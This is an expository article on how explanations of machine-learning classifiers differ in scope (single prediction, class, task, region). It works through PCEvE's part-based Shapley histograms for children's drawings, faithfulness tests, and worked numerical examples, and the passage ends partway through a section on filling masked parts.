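# Sample-level, class-level and task-level explanations of model decisions: definition, construction and testing

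## What the three levels are

Explanations of a machine-learning model's decisions differ in scope. A sample-level explanation accounts for a single output, a class-level explanation for everything the model does with one category of inputs, and a task-level explanation for its behaviour on a whole problem. Researchers often build the broader explanations from narrower ones, which can lose information.

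Take a neural network that receives a scanned pencil drawing of a person, made by a child, and outputs whether the figure is male or female. Such a network is a classifier: a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, here "male" and "female". For every drawing it computes one raw score per class, the logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

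$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

With a logit of 2 for "female" and 0 for "male", the probability of "female" is 0.88. If the "male" logit rises to 1, that probability falls to 0.73, even though the "female" logit is unchanged. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) therefore uses the logits to study one class without interference from the others.

An attribution is a number that measures how much a feature or part of the input contributed to the output. The parts of a drawing can be single pixels, patches of similar pixels, or named parts such as hair, eyes and feet. If covering the hair makes the female logit drop sharply and covering the nose hardly changes it, a method that works by covering parts will give hair the larger number.

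A sample-level explanation gives the reason this network classified a particular drawing as female. A class-level explanation describes what the network relies on across female drawings, and a task-level explanation describes what it relies on to tell male and female drawings apart.

Explanations at different levels can differ even for one network. Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *PCEvE*, trained a classifier to distinguish female drawings from male ones and found that hair contributed most for the female class and feet for the male class. Hair contributed most for the task as a whole, so a reader who saw only the task-level result would not learn that feet contributed most for male drawings.

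A task here is one classification problem together with its dataset, a collection of labelled inputs. This meaning is narrower than the one common among people who work with large language models, who often use the word for one of the many jobs that a single model does, such as translating or summarising. The same drawings can therefore serve two tasks, one with labels for the gender of the figure and the other with labels for the gender of the child who drew it. A network trained on either set of labels needs its own task-level explanation.

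### Local, class and global

Most of the literature uses the older terms "local explanation" for one that covers a single prediction and "global explanation" for one that covers the whole model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) links these to two kinds of trust. A doctor who acts on one diagnosis has to trust that prediction, while a hospital that installs the system has to trust the model.

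Explaining a model over a whole dataset is the older practice. When Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed a way to explain single predictions of any classifier in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, they presented it as a departure from the usual practice of giving one explanation for all the training data. Their example is a classifier that separates points inside a triangle from points outside it. The two coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. Both contribute only along the hypotenuse and at the corners. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives a similar example of a loan model in which income may be enough to settle one applicant's case, whatever the applicant's age, but still be a poor account of the model over all applicants,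 because elsewhere its outputs depend on combinations of features. The paper therefore treats explaining one decision and explaining the whole model as separate problems.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) places class explanations, which summarise the model with regard to one selected class, between local and global explanations. The survey covers methods for explaining language models after training, and its running example is a network that labels film reviews positive or negative. A local explanation might mark the words that made one review positive, while a class explanation might state which concepts, such as a film's genre, account for the positive class. *Melody* (2020), a tool for summarising classifiers, had already distinguished global, local and class explanations, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) has a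 similar middle category called "semi-local".

Sample-level explanations are the same as local explanations, but task-level explanations are narrower than global ones. Madsen and colleagues count as global any account of the entire model with regard to some aspect, such as how it relates words to one another or what grammatical information it contains. This definition is broad enough to include a list of all the model's weights. A task-level explanation describes only what the model relies on over one dataset, so it may change with the dataset even when the model stays fixed. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) similarly criticizes the label "model-level", which researchers apply to two different things without distinguishing them. In one, a model does well on a dataset because it exploits a spurious pattern there, and the natural comparison is with the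 same model on data without the pattern.

Papers use these terms inconsistently, which can mislead readers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) and *GnnXemplar* (2025), which presents a method for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, both use "global" for a result about one class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) uses "class-level" to describe how fine a distinction an explanation draws, so an explanation of a single image can be class-level. For a husky photograph, such an explanation picks out the fur pattern and blue eyes that separate huskies from other dogs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) also puts a level between local and global, but for tissue slides this level is a region or a whole slide. It is safest to ignore the label and check which inputs the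 explanation covers.

### PCEvE and its data

Lee and colleagues built PCEvE (part contribution evaluation based model explanation) for tests in which psychologists assess a child's development or state of mind from a drawing of a person. Human assessors score such drawings part by part, noting whether a hand is missing or a head is too large. The usual explanation of an image classifier is a heat map over pixels, and the reader must work out whether a bright patch means the hair, the ear or the face. PCEvE instead produces a part contribution histogram, with one bar for each named part. At the sample level, it computes the bars by masking the parts in every combination. At the class level, it counts how often each part contributes most across the samples in a class, and at the task level it adds up the counts for all classes.

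It was applied to four tasks, two of which use the same drawings from SCAT (Sketch for Child Art Therapy), a collection open to users in South Korea.

| Task | Images | Classes | Accuracy of the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism screening | 100 drawings, children aged 5 to 12 | autism, typical development | 98.0% |
| Gender of the figure (SCAT) | 28,000 drawings, children aged 7 to 13 | male, female | 95.8% |
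| Gender of the child (SCAT) | the same 28,000 drawings | male, female | 75.5% |
| Car type (Stanford Cars) | 16,185 photographs | nine types, such as cab, coupe and van | 91.8% |

The main model is EfficientNet-B1, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained further on each task. It was chosen from seven networks because it did well across the datasets, although DenseNet-121 scored higher on the gender of the figure (96.5%) and on car types (94.0%).

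The 98.0% accuracy should be read with some caution. Because there were so few drawings, they were split into five groups, and each group served once as the test set for a network trained on the other four. All drawings by one child stayed in the same group, which is good practice. But every child drew at least two figures, so the data come from fifty children at most. The explanations use the version of each network that scored highest on its own test group. If the reported accuracy comes from those same versions, it is somewhat inflated.

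The network's accuracy is 75.5%, and the class-level and task-level histograms include only correctly classified drawings. For this task, these wider explanations therefore leave out about a quarter of the network's decisions.

Explanations are needed even when accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It scored 94.0% on posts held back from training, but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. Explanations of single posts had revealed the problem by listing words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut.

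### The claim to be first

Lee and colleagues may well be right in their narrow claim that no earlier work explained models for assessing figure drawings through statistics of part contributions. But they are wrong to claim more broadly that they are the first to explain a model at class and task level, and that PCEvE is the first approach to give such group-level explanations of classification models.

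Class-wide explanations of image classifiers go back at least to 2013. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels until the score for a chosen class was high, which produced a picture of the class that wasn't based on any particular photograph. The same paper computed heat maps for individual images. Kim and colleagues scored the effect of a concept, such as stripes, on a class, such as zebras. Their score is the share of zebra images for which a small push of the network's internal activity towards "striped" raises the zebra logit. This is closer to PCEvE, whose class-level bars are also shares of a class's images.

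Explanations of whole datasets are no newer. Ribeiro and colleagues put the explanations of many inputs into a table, with a row for each input and a column for each feature, and scored each feature's global importance by the square root of its column's sum. They used these scores to choose a few representative examples for a person to read. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) searched the heat maps of an entire dataset for the strategies behind a classifier's predictions, and its authors believed they were the first to do so partly automatically.

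*NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct counterexample, because it combined all three levels in one method five years before PCEvE. It fitted a simple linear model around each of many inputs and used that model's weights as the local explanation. A weighted average of the weights' sizes over all inputs gave each feature a global score. The same average over only the inputs that the network assigned to one label gave a class score, which the paper described as standing between the data point and the entire dataset.

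PCEvE's method most resembles that of *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021). Both measure how segments of an image change the logit, and both rely on the Shapley value, an averaging rule from game theory, which the 2021 paper approximates. That paper finds its segments by automatic clustering, reports results per image and averages them per class. PCEvE instead starts from parts that people have named, and it counts winners rather than averaging. These differences and the application to children's drawings are roughly what is new in PCEvE.

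### Why a convincing picture is not evidence

A histogram with a tall bar for hair looks sensible whether or not the network uses hair, because many people would use it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a faithful heat map should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

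An explanation can be plausible without matching the model's computation, or match it without being plausible. The word "Posting" was an implausible reason for calling a text atheist, but the model did use it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite case. In their example, a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge relies on a reasonable-looking explanation that does not match the model's computation.

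Ahern and colleagues asked people to compare explanations of a network that recognises handwritten digits. In 83 completed questionnaires, their class-level pictures received 939 of 1,660 votes, more than three rival methods combined. The votes show that people found the pictures convincing, but not that the pictures match the network, because the voters did not know how the network worked. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if they had known, they would not have needed an explanation. Ahern and colleagues ran a separate numerical test to check the match. Lee and colleagues' observation that their histograms agree well with human perception likewise concerns how plausible the histograms seem to people. This agreement would also be a weak guide if the network relied on something the histograms do not include, such as the pressure of the pencil.

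Better performance by users does not show that an explanation reflects the model's reasons either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

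Researchers therefore use sanity checks, which are tests that an explanation should pass if it reflects the model. The name comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which compared the heat maps of several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in an image. The edge detector has no access to the classifier or its training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps and also highlighted areas that seemed relevant to the class. An outline of a bird will look like a good explanation of "bird" whatever the network computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which methods other than heat maps also produced explanations for networks with random weights.

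An explanation can pass a sanity check and still be wrong. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the original check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method ought to meet. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They say the useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. The edge detector has become a standard kind of control. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heat maps for mammograms, includes a map that marks small bright spots without using a classifier. If this map and the heat maps do worse on one group of patients by the same amount, the images alone may be the cause.

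## Choosing what the explanation is about

An explanation's scope includes the number of inputs it covers, the quantity it explains, such as the prediction or its error, and the output it concerns, such as the logit for "female". These choices are largely independent, so an explanation can cover the error on one drawing or the predictions on all of them. Two correct explanations of the same network can differ because they describe different quantities.

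### Prediction, variation or error

Many methods explain a model by removing features and recording what changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fitted 26 such methods into one scheme and found that they track six different quantities. In the table, $F_S(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$ when only the features in the set $S$ are available, and $F(x)$ is the output with all features. The true label is $y$, and the loss $\ell$ measures error, for example as a squared difference. Capital $X$ and $Y$ are random draws from the data, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over them.

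| Quantity | Worth of the feature set $S$ | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $F_S(x)$ | one |
| Error of a prediction | $-\ell(F_S(x), y)$ | one |
| Expected error, over the labels this input could have | $-\mathbb{E}_{Y \mid X=x}[\ell(F_S(x), Y)]$ | one |
| Gap from the full prediction | $-\ell(F_S(x), F(x))$ | one |
| Average error | $-\mathbb{E}[\ell(F_S(X), Y)]$ | all |
| Average gap from the full prediction | $-\mathbb{E}[\ell(F_S(X), F(X))]$ | all |

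The minus signs give a higher worth to features that reduce the error. Each row is a value function, a rule that assigns a worth to any set of features. The most popular way to divide that worth among single features is the Shapley value, the average worth a feature adds over all orders in which the features could be introduced.

Three of the six quantities use the true label. The other three describe what the model does, whether or not it is right.

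Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, work with three value functions. They call them explanation games, because game theory treats the features as players who earn something together:

$$\nu^{\text{loc}}(S) = F_S(x_0), \qquad \nu^{\text{sens}}(S) = \mathrm{Var}[F_S(X)], \qquad \nu^{\text{risk}}(S) = -\mathbb{E}[\ell(F_S(X), Y)]$$

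The local game explains the prediction for one input $x_0$, the sensitivity game explains how much the output varies across the data, and the risk game explains how well the model performs. The local and risk games match the first and fifth rows of the table. The sensitivity game is close to the game in the last row. With squared error and independent features, these two games differ only by a constant, so they give the same Shapley values.

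Two well-known methods belong to different games, though the results of both are often called "feature importance". Covering part of an image and measuring how the score changes belongs to the local game. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature across the dataset and measures the loss of accuracy, belongs to the risk game.

### One model, three games

A small example shows how much the games can differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The model computes $F = x_1 + x_2$, but the true value is $Y = x_1$, so the model has wrongly learned to add $x_2$. The loss is squared error. When a feature is missing, the model's output is averaged over that feature's two values, so the feature contributes 0.

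| Available features | Prediction at (1, 1) | Variance of the output | Minus the mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| both | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| **Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$** | **1 and 1** | **1 and 1** | **1 and −1** |

For the prediction and the variance, each feature adds 1 whether it comes first or second. In the risk game, $x_1$ also adds 1 in either order, taking the value from −1 to 0 if it comes first and from −2 to −1 if it comes second. But $x_2$ lowers the value by 1 in either order, from −1 to −2 if it comes first and from 0 to −1 if it comes second. The two Shapley values sum to 0 because the full model has the same mean squared error as a model that always outputs 0.

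The model uses $x_2$ exactly as much as $x_1$, but $x_2$ only makes the model worse. An explanation of what drives the outputs should therefore give both features equal importance, while an explanation meant to help improve the model should indicate that $x_2$ should be removed.

The harm appears at only some inputs. At (1, 1), the error is 1 with no features, 0 with either feature alone and 1 with both, so both Shapley values for the error of this prediction are 0. At (1, −1), they are 2 and −2. The other two inputs repeat these pairs of values, so the averages over all four inputs are 1 and −1, as in the risk game. The average error in the table by Covert and colleagues relates to the single errors in the same way.

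Negative values also mean different things for a prediction and for risk. The Shapley values for the prediction at (1, −1) are 1 and −1, the same pair as in the risk game, but the prediction's −1 means only that $x_2$ pushed the output down, which could be right or wrong.

PCEvE's bars measure changes in a logit, so they belong to the local game. Its class-level and task-level histograms count those bars, so a tall bar for hair shows that hair changes the network's score but does not show whether hair makes the network more accurate.

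The risk game also has a weakness, because it gives a shortcut a positive value as long as the shortcut reduces the error. In the newsgroup posts used by Ribeiro and colleagues, the word "Posting" would have reduced the error and so received a positive value. The harm from relying on it could appear only on data where the word is no longer linked to atheism, such as their web pages.

It therefore makes sense to compute both a label-free explanation and an error-based one, and to look at the features on which they disagree. This needn't take much more computation than either one alone. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the same outputs $F_S$ can be used for several games, although the two global games need these outputs for many inputs.

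### Between one input and all of them

The inputs can range from a single one to the whole dataset, with every size of group in between. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) covers both ends with one definition: an explanation is a simple model that imitates the complex one well on some region of inputs. For a local explanation, the region is a ball of radius $r$ around the input $x^*$,

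$$B_r(x^*) = \{x : d(x, x^*) \le r\},$$

where $d$ is a distance between inputs. For a global explanation, the region can be all the inputs on which people intend to use the model. On this view a class-level explanation is a regional one whose region is the class.

Class labels don't necessarily divide inputs into the best regions to explain. A network may treat two kinds of female drawing quite differently, and a class-level average would then describe neither kind. Regional methods look for groups of inputs that the model handles uniformly.

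Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, choose regions in which different explanation methods agree. One of their examples is the model

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4,$$

where $x_2$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ and $x_1$ averages zero. If $x_1$ is the only known feature, it contributes nothing, because the two values of $x_2$ cancel out. If all the other features are known too, it contributes $3x_1x_2$. Two reasonable methods can therefore report that $x_1$ has no effect or a large one. Splitting the data by $x_2$ ends the disagreement: the contribution is $3x_1$ where $x_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ where $x_2 = -1$, under either method.

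GRANITE finds such splits with a decision tree that tries many cuts and keeps those that most reduce disagreement. It can do this for any of the three games by computing the averages over one region instead of the whole dataset. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly rentals in Washington's bike-share system. For one type of model, the disagreement between the two kinds of effect fell to 30% of its original size after one level of splits, 12% after two and 4% after three.

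The model's predictions also differed between the regions, peaking at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. An average over all days blurs this difference. In the sensitivity game, the year mattered more than the temperature on working days, but on other days the temperature mattered more after the early morning. A single ranking for the whole dataset would be wrong for one of these groups.

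The method works best when behaviour changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. If an effect changes smoothly, capturing it may take many regions, which makes the explanation hard to read. Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on tables of named features and leave images to future work.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that regions can improve even the explanation of a single input. They consider a model that switches between two formulas:

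$$f = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

All features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Take an input with $x_1 = 0.2$, $x_3 = 0.8$ and a negative $x_6$. The model's output for this input is $x_1 + x_2$, which doesn't use $x_3$. But in half of all orders in which features can be added, $x_3$ is added before $x_6$, when either formula could still apply, and contributes half its value, or 0.4. In the other half it contributes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The same calculation gives only 0.15 for $x_1$, so $x_3$ ranks above a feature that the model did use.

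Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. The Shapley value includes what $x_3$ would contribute if $x_6$ were unknown. That is a real property of the model, but a poor answer for someone who wants to know which features this particular calculation used.

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, trains one model with all features and further models that each lack one feature. For each input, it records how much the error changes when each feature is missing. It then clusters inputs with similar changes and uses the average changes in each cluster as the explanation for every input in it.

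On the switching model, the active formula used 97% of the features that R-LOCO ranked highest, compared with 41% for Shapley values for single predictions and 53% for LIME, the local method of Ribeiro and colleagues. On a harder model, in which features multiply one another, R-LOCO reached 67% and the other two methods 44% each. But R-LOCO differs from those methods in two ways, because it uses regions and it explains the error rather than the prediction. A fairer comparison for the regions is with the same error-based measure computed over the whole dataset, which reached 50% on both models. The regions therefore helped a great deal on the switching model and less on the harder one. Both test models also consist of separate pieces, which suits a regional method.

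R-LOCO can miss regions. If a model outputs $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative, the squared errors look the same on both sides, so clustering them cannot separate the two rules. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed change in the output, which distinguishes them.

*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) searches for a region of inputs and a matching region of outputs, such that inputs inside the input region nearly always lead to outputs in the output region, and other inputs nearly always lead to outputs outside it. The input region itself is the explanation, and it gives a rule for when the model behaves in a certain way.

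### Measuring how global a method is

A method that explains inputs one at a time may still give them all nearly the same explanation. Hill, Bone and colleagues (2025) propose a score for this, Wasserstein Globalness, in *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport*. They run a method on many inputs and treat the resulting attributions as a cloud of points. The cloud can range from a single point, when every input receives the same explanation, to an even spread over all possible explanations.

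The score measures how far the actual cloud lies from the evenly spread one. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other by the cheapest route:

$$G_p(\mu) = \inf_{\pi} \left( \mathbb{E}_{(a,b) \sim \pi}\left[ d(a,b)^p \right] \right)^{1/p}$$

Here $\mu$ is the cloud of explanations, shifted so that its average is zero. Each $\pi$ is one way of pairing its points $a$ with points $b$ of the even cloud, $d$ is the distance between two explanations, and the infimum is taken over all pairings to find the smallest overall distance. For attributions, the even cloud fills a ball just large enough to hold the explanations of every method under comparison. The result is divided by the score obtained when all explanations are identical. That case then scores 1, and the even cloud scores 0.

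Hill and colleagues chose this distance because, unlike entropy, a common measure of spread, it depends on how different the explanations are. When they replaced a set of one-number explanations with their absolute values, many of the explanations moved closer together. The globalness score rose from 0.43 to 0.60, but the entropy stayed at 2.09.

Hill and colleagues intend the globalness score as a tie-breaker between methods that are about equally faithful. On handwritten digits, four methods scored between 98.1 and 98.2 on one test of faithfulness, and they would choose the most global one, much as one prefers the simpler of two equally accurate models. High globalness alone does not make a method good, because a method that returned the same random numbers for every input would have a globalness score of 1.

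How global an explanation should be depends on the data. In one experiment, the points formed two clusters, and a different feature separated the classes in each. SAGE, which gives one set of importances for a whole dataset, could not represent both clusters and often picked the wrong feature. The most accurate method in this experiment was also among the least global.

The score generally fell as Hill and colleagues added explanations from more image classes. This suggests that explanations vary less within a class than across a task, which would favour summarising them class by class. But each explanation covered the output for the image's own class, so adding classes changed which outputs were explained as well as which inputs were used, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

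The score is also hard to estimate when explanations have many dimensions, as heat maps do, because the number of samples needed to estimate Wasserstein distances grows quickly with dimension. A score of 1 also doesn't guarantee that one explanation fits all inputs. Suppose a method gives a single feature $+1$ for half of the inputs and $-1$ for the other half. With $p = 2$, the setting in the experiments, the Wasserstein distance between these explanations and an even spread from −1 to 1 is $\sqrt{1/3}$. A method that gives every input the same explanation, which the shift moves to 0, is at the same distance, so both methods score 1.

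### One class, a group or a contrast

The choice of which output to explain can completely change the explanation. Covert and colleagues observe that, for classifiers with several classes, methods usually explain the output for the class of interest, sometimes after converting it to log-odds. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits.

The drawing discussed earlier has a logit of 2 for "female" and 0 for "male". If covering the hair lowers both logits by 1, an explanation of the female logit gives hair a value of 1. An explanation of the difference between the logits gives it 0, because the difference is still 2 and the probability of "female" is still 0.88. In this case, hair raises the score for "female" without affecting the choice between the classes.

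*Rethinking Saliency Maps* sorts such questions along two axes in a scheme called RFxG (reference frame by granularity). The reference frame is either one class or a comparison with an alternative, and the granularity is either a single class or a group of related classes. For a photograph of a sports car, the questions include:

- Why a sports car?
- Why a sports car and not a convertible?
- Why a sports car and not any other car?
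- Why a car?
- Why a car and not a truck?

A heat map is easy to misread if readers aren't told which question it is meant to answer. Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the network classified the image as a dog rather than a cat. The same questions apply to many images at once. In PCEvE's car task, for example, one could ask what separates cabs from vans across all photographs of cabs.

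To test maps for the different questions, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* blacks out the most highlighted 10% of an image, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and follows the class probabilities. For "Why a car?", the score is the area under the curve of

$$\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{k \in G} \left( f_k(x) - f_k(x_\alpha) \right),$$

where $G$ is the group of car classes, $f_k$ the probability of class $k$, and $x_\alpha$ the image with a share $\alpha$ of its pixels blacked out. A good map makes the probabilities of the car classes fall quickly. For "Why a car and not a truck?", the probabilities of the truck classes should also rise.

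For one network on ImageNet, the best method scored about 46 on "Why a car?" questions, 36 on contrasts between groups, 25 on contrasts between two classes, and only 5 on contrasts between a class and the rest of its group. The paper concludes that groups are easier to explain than single classes. That is plausible, since sports cars and convertibles share most of their visible features, but the scores are weak evidence because they have no common scale. The score for two classes measures the gap in probability that remains after masking, while the others measure changes from the original image. The score of 46 for "Why a car?" is also hard to interpret. Probabilities add up to at most one, so the average drop in a group of five classes cannot exceed 20 percentage points, and the score must be in some other unit. It is therefore safer to use the scores to compare methods on the same question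 than to compare different questions.

### A second meaning of "local" and "global"

Some papers use "local" and "global" for two ways of explaining a single input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call an attribution local if it describes how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, which is the gradient. They call it global if it describes the feature's whole effect compared with a baseline such as zero. The simplest estimate of that effect is the gradient multiplied by the input.

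Their example is a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The gradients for the two investments are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is far better spent on the second. Suppose someone has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives contributions of \$105,000 and \$10,000, which ranks the first investment well ahead. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient helps a person decide what to change, while the product accounts for the result they already have.

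In a linear model like this one, the two meanings even lead to opposite labels. The gradient is the same for every investor, so the "local" attribution holds across the whole dataset, whereas the "global" attribution depends on the amounts invested and changes from one investor to the next.

In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) adopt this usage of "global" and "local", warn that it differs from another in the literature, and advise comparing the two kinds of attribution separately. The usage also appears in the documentation for Captum, a library of explanation methods. Its *Integrated Gradients* page calls the attribution "global" when the `multiply_by_inputs` option is on and "local" when it is off, though even the "global" attribution explains only one input.

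### From question to settings

Writing down the quantity, the inputs and the output before choosing a method avoids most of these confusions. For the figure drawings and the car photographs, the settings could look like this:

| Question | Quantity | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the network score this drawing as female? | prediction | this drawing | female logit |
| Why female and not male? | prediction | this drawing | female logit minus male logit |
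| Which parts made this prediction wrong? | error | this drawing and its label | loss |
| What raises the score for "cab" in photographs of cabs? | prediction, summarised | all photographs of cabs | cab logit |
| What separates cabs from vans? | prediction, summarised | all photographs of cabs and vans | cab logit minus van logit |
| What makes the female score vary? | variance | all drawings | female logit |
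| Which parts make the network accurate? | average error | all drawings and their labels | loss |

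## Explaining one prediction

To explain a single prediction with PCEvE, Lee and colleagues go through four steps:

1. They locate $K$ parts and put a rectangle around each. The SCAT drawings come with rectangles for 18 parts, of which they use seven: eyes, nose, ears, mouth, hands, feet and hair. In the car photographs, a detection program finds five: doors, lights, glass, side glass and wheels.
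2. They make a version of the image for every combination of visible and covered parts, $2^K$ in all. The average pixel value of the image fills each covered rectangle. Everything outside the rectangles, such as the torso, stays visible.
3. They run the network on every version and record the logits.
4. They compute each part's Shapley value from those logits and draw it as a bar.

A drawing with seven parts takes 128 runs of the network, and a photograph with five parts takes 32. All the bars come from the same runs.

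If $P$ is the set of all parts and $f(x^S)$ is the logit when only the parts in $S$ are visible, the Shapley value of part $k$ is

$$\psi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\left[f(x^{S \cup \{k\}}) - f(x^S)\right].$$

The bracket is the change in the logit when part $k$ is added to the parts in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the parts in $S$ come before $k$ when the parts are uncovered in random order, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods.

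### An example with three parts

Suppose the only parts are hair, eye and nose, and the network gives these logits for "female":

| Visible parts | Logit |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| hair | 3 |
| eye | 1 |
| nose | 0 |
| hair and eye | 5 |
| hair and nose | 3 |
| eye and nose | 1 |
| all three | 5 |

There are six orders in which to uncover the parts, and the Shapley value is the average of what a part adds in each:

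| Order | Hair adds | Eye adds | Nose adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| hair, eye, nose | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| hair, nose, eye | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| eye, hair, nose | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| eye, nose, hair | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| nose, hair, eye | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| nose, eye, hair | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **1.5** | **0** |

Hair alone is worth 3 and the eye alone 1, but together they are worth 5. The Shapley value splits the extra point equally between them.

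Other measures need fewer runs but treat this point differently. Uncovering each part on its own gives 3, 1 and 0, which leaves out the extra point. Covering each part in turn in the complete drawing gives 4, 2 and 0, which counts it twice. With seven parts, either measure would take eight runs instead of 128, but its bars would not generally add up to the change in the logit.

### The four axioms

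The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the output with all parts visible minus the output with none.
- **Symmetry:** two parts that add the same amount to every set of other parts get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a part that never changes the output gets 0.
- **Linearity:** if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

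By linearity, the bars for "female rather than male" are the bars for the female logit minus those for the male logit, so they need no further runs.

The example also shows why no other rule satisfies the axioms. Its logits are the sum of three simple games: one adds 3 whenever the hair is visible, one adds 1 whenever the eye is visible, and one adds 1 only when both are. In each game, the dummy axiom gives zero to parts that don't affect the result, and symmetry and efficiency require an equal split among the parts that do. Linearity then adds up the shares, giving 3 + 0.5 for the hair and 1 + 0.5 for the eye. Any value function that is 0 when no parts are visible is a sum of such games, some of which may have negative values.

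Lee and colleagues state efficiency without subtracting the output for no parts, which is correct only if that output is 0. A real drawing with all seven parts covered still shows a torso, so its output may not be 0. If its logit is 2 and the full drawing's is 5, the bars add up to 3 rather than 5.

Lee and colleagues also divide every bar in their sample histograms by the largest one. Values of 3.5, 1.5 and 0 then look the same as values of 0.35, 0.15 and 0, although the parts hardly affect the logit in the second case. The histograms should also include the original values and the logit for no parts.

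### Pixels or named parts

Using named parts as features makes the exact calculation feasible. Even using all 18 annotated parts would take 262,144 runs per drawing, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact values generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. A drawing at Lee and colleagues' size has 37,632 pixels. With that many features, methods have to estimate the values, for instance by averaging over randomly selected orders.

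Named parts also need less interpretation than a heat map, but the histogram can only include parts that somebody chose beforehand. If the network relied on the torso, or on where the figure stands on the page, no bar would show it, while a map over pixels might at least show the torso. The rectangles are also imprecise. One drawn around the hair may include some of the face, and the histogram then attributes the effect of both to the hair.

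Errors in locating the parts seem to matter less, at least for drawings. Lee and colleagues compared class-level histograms based on the dataset's own rectangles with histograms based on rectangles from a detector. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions.

### What to put in the gap

A network takes a complete image as input, so covering a part means replacing its pixels with other values. The average pixel value works fairly well for pencil drawings. In SCAT it is about 0.98 on a scale where 1 is white, so a covered hand looks almost as if the child had never drawn it.

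That creates a problem, because psychologists treat a missing hand as a sign and the network may have learned to do the same. If removing the hands lowers the logit, the drawn hands may have supported the class, or the network may have treated their absence as evidence against it. In a photograph of a car, the same filling leaves a flat patch unlike anything in the training images.

Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to fill gaps. Here $x_S$ stands for the visible features, $X_{-S}$ for random values of the missing ones, and $b$ for a fixed baseline, such as zero or the average of the data:

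| Filling | Output when only $S$ is visible | Model runs for each $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $F(x_S, b_{-S})$ | one |
| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[F(x_S, X_{-S})]$ | many |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | many |

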